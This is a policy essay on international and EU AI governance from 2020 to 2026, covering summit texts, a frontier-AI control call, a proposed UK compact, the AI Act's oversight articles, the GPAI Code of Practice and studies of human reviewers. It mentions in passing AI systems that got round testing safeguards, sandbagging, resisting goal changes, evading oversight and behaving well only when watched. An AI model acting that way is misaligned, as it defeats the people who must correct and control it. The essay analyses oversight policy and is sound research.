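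The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had also changed its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Its work seems to have continued. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss how to evaluate AI agents, and completed their first joint guidance on best practice. The new name is in some ways more accurate, since measurement is what the members do, but it would equally cover a government that measured how well a model writes software and never tested whether it resists correction.

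Several other things changed along with the breadth of the agenda. Britain invited a small group to Bletchley and every country represented there signed, while the Paris summit had participants from more than 100 countries, so a longer list of signatories was likely whatever the text contained. Each host also shaped the agenda around its own interests. Britain wanted a safety summit, France promoted open models and public-interest AI, and India emphasised development. The American government changed three weeks before the Paris summit. The texts also became less demanding, which would attract support with or without extra subjects. With four summits and at least four other changes, nobody can isolate the effect of breadth.

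### Narrower calls in 2026

In September 2026 some governments tried the opposite approach in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which acknowledges the benefits of AI in a few lines and then turns to capable systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported the call and sought mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (The Hague Insider, 2026) notes that the United States and China were not among the supporters.

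The call does better than the summit texts on most of the four questions. According to Darth Sahara's summary for a Russian technology site, *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ* (2026), the signatories ask companies for clear safety protocols, testing before deployment, and enough access for independent evaluators to find the risks. They also want the UN to consider a body that would develop standards and convene governments when models reach agreed levels of capability. However, the call is not binding and specifies no testing methods, capability levels or penalties.

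The call had the backing of 21 countries, compared with 87 for the New Delhi declaration, which fits the coalition claim that a narrow text attracts fewer signatories. The comparison is loose because only the call proposed mandatory rules. The most important signatories for frontier AI are the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, and they signed the New Delhi declaration only because it left out control.

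The recent behaviour of AI systems seems a simpler explanation for Finland's call for control than the coalition claim, because the call begins with that behaviour. Finland's role might seem to support the coalition claim, since Finland was not at Bletchley in its own right and signed the broad texts in Paris and New Delhi before publishing the call. According to Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, Finland was also among the governments and companies that pledged on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents.

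Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed "narrow agreements that all countries can support" at a UN Security Council meeting in September, and gave a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as an example. Nearly every government could sign such a ban, partly because a treaty already prohibits these weapons. No equivalent treaty covers control of AI. A narrow agreement on control would have to settle what control means, who checks it and what happens to a model that fails, all questions the broad declarations had avoided.

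### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He was particularly worried about systems that could improve themselves without human direction, the same danger that the EU's experts had described in footnote 20 and then deleted. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

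Burnham's warning relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell. They wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (quoted in Self, 2026, *Burnham*). They also reported that technical alignment remains unsolved, with "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

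The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the Compact:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly, and governments and the public hear about the risks.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
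- AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from "bad actors".

The Compact is a different kind of bundle from the earlier ones. Openness and independent checks would supply the evidence and the outside examiner that clauses on control usually lack, so they support the guardrail on control instead of drawing attention away from it. Only the last guardrail resembles the general hopes of the other summit texts. The Compact omits fairness, privacy, jobs, climate and access to computing resources, the last of which filled much of the New Delhi declaration. If breadth does win support, the Compact has little to offer G20 members such as India, Brazil and South Africa, apart from Burnham's promise to open the institute's expertise to other countries.

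The guardrail on control covers technical alignment, monitoring and oversight in one sentence, but some parts are easier to apply than others. "AI does what we want" leaves open who "we" are. A Chinese official could take it to mean that AI does what the state wants, which is an established meaning of "controllable" in Chinese policy. The part about noticing faults and stepping in is easier to check. An inspector could plant 20 faults in a running system and count how many the operators find and correct within an hour. The government would still have to decide how many faults the operators may miss, and whether the test must include a system with an incentive to hide its faults.

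"Always" is also stronger than the wording governments had used in the summit texts, and it is unqualified. Given the institute's letter, nobody could currently guarantee compliance for much more capable systems, so the principle needs a rule for what developers must do when the evidence is missing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, offered one at the Security Council in September. According to Xinhua, he said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that the systems can be aligned, monitored and kept safe, a condition that Burnham's guardrails do not include.

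The institute is meant to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. It said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), written in October, that it was not seeking to mandate requirements and that best practice developed with companies could later inform formal standards. Developers would therefore follow the proposed standards voluntarily at first.

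At the start of December the Compact was still a proposal. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China. China may be easier to persuade, since President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety in November while President Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A White House official had already said that the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, 2026). Britain could try to avoid that objection by using existing national institutes for the independent checks, though the American institute had stopped publishing its research.

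## 2021 to 2026: from principles to law in the European Union

The Manchester Compact would rely at first on voluntary standards, but the European Union already has a binding law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2024), the Council, where national governments negotiate, settled its position in December 2022, the European Parliament settled its own in June 2023, and the two reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023.

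The AI Act turned the expert group's 2019 guidelines on human oversight and transparency into duties for "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. The Act's reference to alignment came from the Bletchley Declaration and appears in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. A voluntary code later expanded that recital into detailed instructions on loss of control.

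### Article 14 and the overseer

A system counts as high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in an annex, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and border control, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or a similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

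The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has its own duties under Article 26. The text changed in several places between the Commission's proposal and the law.

| Provision | Proposal, 2021 | Law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Design for oversight (Article 14) | Overseers can "fully understand" the system, override it and stop it | Overseers can "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limits; a stop must leave it in a safe state |
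| Choice of overseers (Article 26) | Competence and training appear only in a recital | Deployers must assign people with competence, training, authority and support |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Instructions covering purpose, accuracy, risks and oversight measures | The same, plus any technical means the system has of explaining its output |
| Explanation for people affected (Article 86) | None | A right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

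"Properly" is weaker than the proposal's "fully", but nobody fully understands a large neural network, so a strict reading of the proposal would have made many systems unlawful. The final version, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 14 Human oversight*, also requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This partly restores the idea, from the expert group's December 2018 draft, that more autonomous systems need stricter governance.

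The Council weakened one clause for a reason unrelated to the law's breadth. The proposal barred anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face matched in a crowd, until two people had confirmed it. The Council added an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where national or EU law treats the rule as disproportionate. Governments thus loosened the rule for their own agencies, and they would have had the same reason to do so in a law that dealt only with oversight.

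The recital on oversight comes closest to the engineers' concern. In the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act, oversight measures should where appropriate guarantee constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself", and overseers should have the necessary competence. Both ideas were in a recital of the 2021 proposal. Legislators wrote the competence requirement into Article 26, where it binds deployers, but left the constraints on the system's behaviour in the recital. An inspector can therefore penalise a hospital for assigning an untrained overseer, but if a system learned to work around its stop button, the inspector would have to argue that nobody could "effectively" oversee it.

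### Explanations for deployers and for the people affected

Article 13 requires a provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures. The instructions need to include information on how the system can explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose system cannot explain its output can leave this out.

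Parliament's 2023 version of Article 13 went further than the final text. It would have required that deployers understand the system well enough to explain its decisions to the people affected. It would also have required providers to use all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make the output interpretable. That duty would have grown as interpretability research advanced, and the final article has no equivalent.

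The 2019 guidelines said that people whose lives an AI system significantly affects should be able to demand an explanation, but the Commission's 2021 proposal gave them no such right. Parliament added one, which became Article 86. It applies to decisions that are based on most kinds of listed high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain "clear and meaningful" explanations from the deployer. Parliament's version would also have required the explanation to cover the input data, but the final text left this out. A woman refused housing benefit because of an old address, for example, could learn that her address counted against her but not which address the program had used. She could still request her data separately under the General Data Protection Regulation.

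Courts have interpreted the data protection rules, unlike the lists of principles. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Having a bank employee sign off every score therefore doesn't necessarily exempt the process from the rules. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

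Such an explanation tells the customer what to dispute or change, though it shows an engineer little of how the model works.

### How the Bletchley wording reached recital 110

The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. In June 2023, Parliament proposed requiring providers to design foundation models to achieve "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity", with independent experts involved in the assessment. This would have made interpretability and corrigibility, two of the safety engineers' main aims, part of binding law, in a text that also covered discrimination, copyright and energy use. The word "appropriate" was vague, but a provider would have had to show some method of assessing whether its model accepted correction.

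Negotiators dropped the general design requirement, and corrigibility with it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a national developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that might have had to comply. Under the compromise that followed, all providers of general-purpose models have duties on documentation and copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models, but only those whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate and reduce that risk. Because the opposition came from governments that wanted lighter rules, competition between countries explains the loss of corrigibility better than the number of subjects in the Act does.

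A phrase from the Bletchley Declaration entered the AI Act during the same weeks. According to *Recital 110*, international approaches have identified a need to attend to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The EU had signed the declaration on 1 November 2023, five weeks before the political agreement on the Act. Most of the recital's other risks come almost word for word from the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published two days before the declaration. They include help with chemical or biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. The G7 list does not mention alignment, so the recital would probably not have mentioned it either if the Bletchley summit had taken place a few months later.

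The wording was in place by January 2024. IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* reports that a Euractiv journalist published an 892-page comparison of the negotiating texts that month. A consolidated draft from the same month gives the recital's origin as "GSC", presumably the Council's General Secretariat. If so, an official probably assembled the recital from two recent international texts, and there is no sign that anybody negotiated over the phrase. The phrase spread much as the OECD's definition of an AI system did, because it was available when legislators needed wording on the subject.

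The G7 code also includes a commitment to advance research on explainability and interpretability. The EU's drafters adopted the list of risks but not that commitment.

The AI Act's binding articles barely address alignment. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft. An annex on technical documentation mentions alignment by name. It requires providers to describe, where applicable, how they adapted a model, including by alignment and fine-tuning, but not to show that the alignment training worked.

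### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, covers most of what the AI Act's articles leave out. Independent experts drafted it over about ten months with comments from nearly a thousand participants. Yoshua Bengio, who had doubted the word "assured" in the Asilomar list, chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce risk. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such risk.

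The Code names four risks that these providers must always assess: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An appendix on the sources of risk distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, as ministers had done in Seoul. The abilities include evading human oversight and recognising when it is being evaluated. The tendencies include misalignment with human intent and harmful resistance to having its goals changed, which is the opposite of corrigibility.

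For each risk, a provider that has signed the Code should work through these steps:

1. Gather existing evidence, evaluate the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
2. Compare the result with limits it set in advance, allowing a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
3. Add safeguards, or hold back the model, if the risk is not acceptable.
4. Send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally before release, and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

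The model report should describe how the provider intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow and how it should rank them. The report should also justify the decision to release the model and identify conditions that would invalidate that justification. Providers must also document their evaluations and give the AI Office random samples of the inputs and outputs. Independent evaluators should normally test the model too, with exceptions, such as when a provider cannot find a qualified one.

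Evaluators must guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. Neither Article 14 nor any of the broad lists of principles addresses this problem. The Code mentions possible safeguards, including ways to make a model's chain of reasoning visible and to defend against a model that undermines its other safeguards.

Judged by the four questions, this is the strongest technical text in the European series. It covers the model itself, it requires the signatory to act, and an outsider with access can examine the evidence. Its weakness is that each provider sets its own limits. If a model resisted a change to its goals in 3 of 1,000 trials, a provider with a limit of 1 in 1,000 would have to hold the model back, but a provider with a limit of 1 in 100 would not. The AI Office can object to a limit it finds too generous, but it has no agreed number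 to cite.

The first draft, from November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination among the risks every provider would have to assess. The drafters later removed it, which dismayed civil society groups, though providers must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks. The drafters thus weakened the social commitment and kept the technical one, the opposite of what the dilution claim predicts for a document with such a wide range of participants. The chairs' expertise and the narrow legal concept of systemic risk probably explain this.

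The Code is also unusual in that companies can sign its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security separately. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, complaining that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Meta signed nothing, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the whole Code. For xAI, adding other subjects to the safety commitments made the package less attractive, which is the opposite of what the coalition claim implies. But xAI is only one company, and its attitude to copyright law may be a poor guide to how a government would behave.

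### What reviewers catch

Article 14 relies on a suitably equipped person noticing when a system goes wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared the policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He argued that the policies may also do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe and let an agency blame the employee who was supposed to correct it.

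For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but the participants' own biases still affected those decisions. In later interviews, professionals prioritized their company's interests over fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

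The reviewers worked in the relevant professions and did tasks close to those the Act classes as high-risk. But this was an experiment with no real jobs or loans at stake, and reviewers who expected an audit might have been more careful. A preference for men shows up across many recommendations, and each reviewer sees them one at a time, which makes the result less surprising.

Experienced people are less likely to accept an AI system's mistakes, but they still often do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating in about 80 percent of cases when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. A hospital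 could satisfy Article 26 with qualified, trained and authorised overseers who still missed more than half of the system's mistakes.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at a task and to worsen them when the AI was better.

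If a program gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer overturns 5 that were wrong and 10 that were right, the final score is 85. The reviewer improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct, which becomes harder as the program improves. The case for reviewing each decision on grounds of accuracy therefore weakens as systems get better, though there are other reasons to have a reviewer.

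Some evidence is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a screening tool to display some wrong risk scores. The call workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. They could compare the score with other information about the families, which a reviewer who sees only the file the program has read cannot do.

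### Whether explanations help the reviewer

Article 13 rests on the idea that information about a system improves oversight. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some could see how a simple model calculated its predictions, while others saw only the result. Those who saw the calculation were better at predicting what the model would do. But they were no better at following it when that would have helped, and were worse at noticing its large errors on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers thought the extra detail had probably overloaded them.

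In another set of experiments, on classifying reviews and answering law school admission questions, Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021). An explanation can act as an argument for the answer, and a fluent argument can persuade people even when the answer is wrong.

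Changing how people use AI advice may reduce overreliance more than giving them more information. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 participants make decisions with AI support. Some designs forced participants to think first, for example by making them commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. A regulator who wanted oversight to work could require such a procedure and then measure how many planted errors the reviewers caught. Article 14 makes overseers aware of overreliance, which is easier for everyone but has weaker evidence behind it.

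None of these experiments is evidence against the right to an explanation in Article 86, because a rejected applicant who uses an explanation to contest a decision has a motive to find mistakes in it and knows her own circumstances.

### Why approving decisions does not check goals

Suppose a bank wants borrowers who will repay in full, and trains a program on loans for which it has one year of repayment records. The program learns to pick borrowers who will keep up their payments for a year, because the records don't distinguish them from borrowers who will repay in full. Some of them are paying with money borrowed elsewhere. A loan officer checks each recommendation, sees a steady income and a clean record, and approves it. When defaults rise in the second year, the bank finds out that the program has been selecting for the wrong thing.

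This is the coin agent's fault in an office: while both goals recommend the same loans, checking each loan cannot separate them.

Reviewers who check only a sample of decisions can also miss rare failures. If a system does something seriously wrong in 1 of every 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who checks 300 random decisions has a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one case. If the reviewer recognises only half of such cases, the chance of catching one is 14 percent. And if the system can detect which decisions people will review, its good behaviour in those decisions is not evidence that it behaves well in the others.

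Evidence about goals has to come from situations where the possible goals lead to different actions. The bank could test the program on older loans with five years of records. A model developer could compare a model's behavior when it appears to be watched with its behavior when it does not, or study its internal workings for signs of its goals. These methods provide some evidence about goals, though they still leave doubt. They are closer to what the Code requires of model providers than to anything Article 14 requires of a lender.

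Reviewing single decisions can still achieve a good deal. The officer may know that an applicant's employer closed last week. The applicant can appeal to someone with the authority to change the result, and someone can stop the system when it fails obviously. Reviews can also provide evidence about the system if someone collects them. If officers normally override 40 recommendations in 1,000 but 200 in 1,000 for self-employed applicants, the bank has a reason to investigate the program, even though no single override proves much.

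The Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and inform providers of problems, and it requires providers to keep a plan for monitoring their products after sale. *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls this systemic oversight. It seems a better use of reviewers than relying on each of them to catch errors in individual cases.

### The delay

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Euronews (2025) reported that it would delay until December 2027 the rules for systems that analyse CVs, school exams or loan applications. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

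Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The legislators said they set these dates mainly because the technical standards were late and many member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards became available, with these dates as the latest possible start. The adopted text has fixed dates, so the duties should begin even if the standards are still missing.

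The delay also permanently exempts more systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. A company that launches a recruitment program in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design can keep selling it without ever meeting Article 14. Under the old timetable, the cut-off would have been 16 months earlier.

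Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its start date is still 2 August 2026. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Because of this delay and the exemption for existing systems, it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before December 2027.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they only give Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the demands on high-risk systems were excessive from the start, and the omnibus does leave the core of Article 14 unchanged, but some related changes are substantive. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level. Overseers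 of high-risk systems will still need competence and training under Article 26, but the duty towards everyone else who works with AI is now much harder to breach.

Legislators also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. AI in factory robots, for example, will have to meet requirements that the Commission must add to the separate machinery rules by August 2028. These requirements should provide a consistent level of protection. For other products, the Commission can limit specific duties, including those on oversight, where existing safety law protects people equally well. The Commission can no longer impose a common template for monitoring plans. Instead, it must publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. Because the template is voluntary, different providers' findings will be harder to compare.

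### Standards and enforcement

A harmonised standard would give Article 14 the test it lacks. Companies that follow one are presumed to comply with the law, so they have a strong reason to use it. The Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies for a set of standards in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development. Auditors therefore have an agreed method for checking how a company organises its work, but none for checking whether people can effectively oversee its product.

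National authorities and the AI Office divide enforcement between them. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and companies that breach the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The omnibus makes the AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. For example, if an AI developer sells a recruitment assistant based on its own model and a German staffing agency uses it, the AI Office will check whether the design allows oversight, while a German authority will check whether the agency's overseers are competent. If oversight fails, each authority may find that the problem falls under the other's responsibility.

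Under its new powers, the AI Office can inspect premises, appoint outside experts, and order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them. To enforce its orders, it can impose payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. An explanation demanded by a regulator with experts and access is much closer to interpretability than any explanation owed to a deployer or a rejected applicant, provided the office has staff who can judge it. A recital in the omnibus calls on the Commission to allocate adequate resources, including enough permanent technical specialists, but sets no number.

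For general-purpose models, the duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that decline must still meet Article 55 and show the Commission how they do so. Following the Code doesn't carry the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. European Parliament Research notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. Until it does, each provider will propose its own way of measuring whether a model resists correction, and the AI Office will have to decide case by case whether to accept it.

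## 2020 to 2026: what was carried out

The EU's duties on human oversight do not apply yet, so nobody can measure their effect. The United States offers more evidence, because federal agencies have had binding orders on AI since 2019 and companies have made voluntary pledges to the White House since 2023. Researchers have also examined which AI risks federal documents cover and in how much detail.

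### Mentions and details in 684 documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents on AI dated January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills and executive orders. Each document has a score from 1 to 3 for each of 24 risks. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, and 2 means a brief mention with no specific measures against it. A 3, or "good coverage", requires explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in at least a paragraph. A bill that named misaligned systems as one reason to fund a study would probably score 2, while one that set out how an agency must test for them would score 3.

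| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed treatment | Mentions as a share of all 684 | Detailed treatment as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 | 6% | 26% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 | 72 | 24% | 44% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 27% | 26% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 13% | 43% |
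| Loss of human agency | 64 | 16 | 9% | 25% |

Federal documents mention privacy, which has been a subject of law for decades, almost five times as often as AI systems with goals of their own, so drafters seem to have mostly left alignment out. For each risk, though, about a quarter of the documents that mention it treat it in detail. Security flaws in AI systems appear in 332 documents, more than any other risk, but only 22 percent of those documents treat them in detail.

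The categories fit this comparison poorly. "Lack of transparency or interpretability" covers both explanations for the public and the study of a model's workings, so the 72 detailed documents might contain very little about the latter. The 64 mentions are not a count of oversight clauses, because "loss of human agency" is about people handing important decisions to AI and losing control over their lives. A document also counts only if it addresses the risk itself, so a law that required an official to review every decision could score 1 if it didn't describe the danger.

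Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, assigned the scores for a wider project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that mapped about 1,000 documents. The project's researchers had compared models with expert reviewers on only six documents. They warn in the MIT AI Risk Repository that the model tended to count general language about governance as coverage of a risk. There are so few mentions of misaligned goals that if just three of the ten detailed documents deserved a score of 2, the share would fall from 26 to 18 percent.

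Hung and colleagues included proposals, so a bill that died in committee counts as much as an executive order. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which runs the archive that holds the documents, has also analysed the 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, a set closer to what took effect. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) links to that analysis.

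The 684 documents also include much more than lists of principles. One, a section of an act on flood forecasting, discusses machine learning as a possible research priority. The published counts don't separate documents on one subject from documents on many. Someone could use the same data to check whether alignment gets more detail in narrow documents than in broad ones, which would test the dilution claim much more directly.

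### Agencies under binding orders

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked how far US federal agencies had carried out three binding measures on AI (two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020). Using public information, they could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. They also examined up to 220 agencies for compliance with transparency requirements. Nearly half had not published an inventory of their uses of AI, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

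One of these measures, Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, is a broad list of principles. It calls for government AI to be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored, among other things. It also says agencies should maintain mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" programs that stray from their intended use. The OECD's later clause on overriding and decommissioning systems is similar, but is not backed by a presidential order.

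Outsiders could check agencies' websites for the inventories that the same order required, but they had no similar way to check whether an agency could switch off a faulty program. Lacking a list of its programs makes that harder for an agency, though publishing a perfect list may not leave it any better prepared. The verification rate also understates what agencies did if some acted without publishing anything.

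A later Stanford review looked mainly at whether agencies had appointed chief AI officers and published plans for complying with newer directives. FedScoop reported that the review found progress, but also limited transparency, too few resources and inconsistent compliance. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, an overview of the university's work on the subject since 2019, calls for senior leaders who can get agencies to comply consistently.

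These findings support the claim that the body in charge matters, and they also indicate that legal force is not enough without staff and leadership. They are less useful for judging bundling, because none of the three measures was a narrow order on safety or oversight, and a narrow order given to the same understaffed agencies might have fared just as badly.

### What governments and companies report about themselves

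Most of the evidence on how the OECD principles were carried out comes from governments. The OECD published implementation reports in 2021 and 2023, before the five-year report that accompanied the 2024 revision. They describe national strategies, advisory bodies, funding programmes and similar initiatives, and show that many governments were active on AI.

It is much harder to tell whether the principles caused this activity. China never adhered to the OECD's text and had published a national AI plan two years before that text existed. The reports also record policies more easily than results. A government might report a strategy with a chapter on trustworthy AI, and the OECD could list it as an example of implementation even if staff at the country's hospitals had no way to override diagnostic software.

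In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, a questionnaire in which developers describe how they follow the code. That spring it published the first reports, from about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies. The questions cover risk assessment, security, transparency, governance, marking of AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society, so the questionnaire is almost as broad as a list of principles.

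A common format makes companies easier to compare, and filling it in may help a company notice questions it can't answer. But participation is voluntary, organisations write their own answers, and the OECD doesn't audit or score them. If a developer writes that it tests its models for resistance to correction, readers learn that it claims to have such a test, but they may not learn how often models fail it or what happens when they do.

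### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments addressed a narrower group than the OECD principles, but they still ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to protecting children and using AI against climate change and cancer.

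*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

The results for individual promises are more useful than the averages because some promises were much more specific than others. The middle column in this table is a rough judgement of how easily an outsider could tell what each promise required a company to do.

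| Promise | How specific | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Fairly specific | All 16 companies |
| Mark AI-generated images and sound | Specific | 84% on average among the eight companies with such models |
| Offer rewards to outsiders who find flaws | Specific | 34% on average; eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | Specific | 17% on average; 11 companies scored zero |
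| Share risk information with governments | Fairly specific | Two companies |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Vague | Two companies |

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9 percent for this commitment, but the company scores they report imply about 17.)

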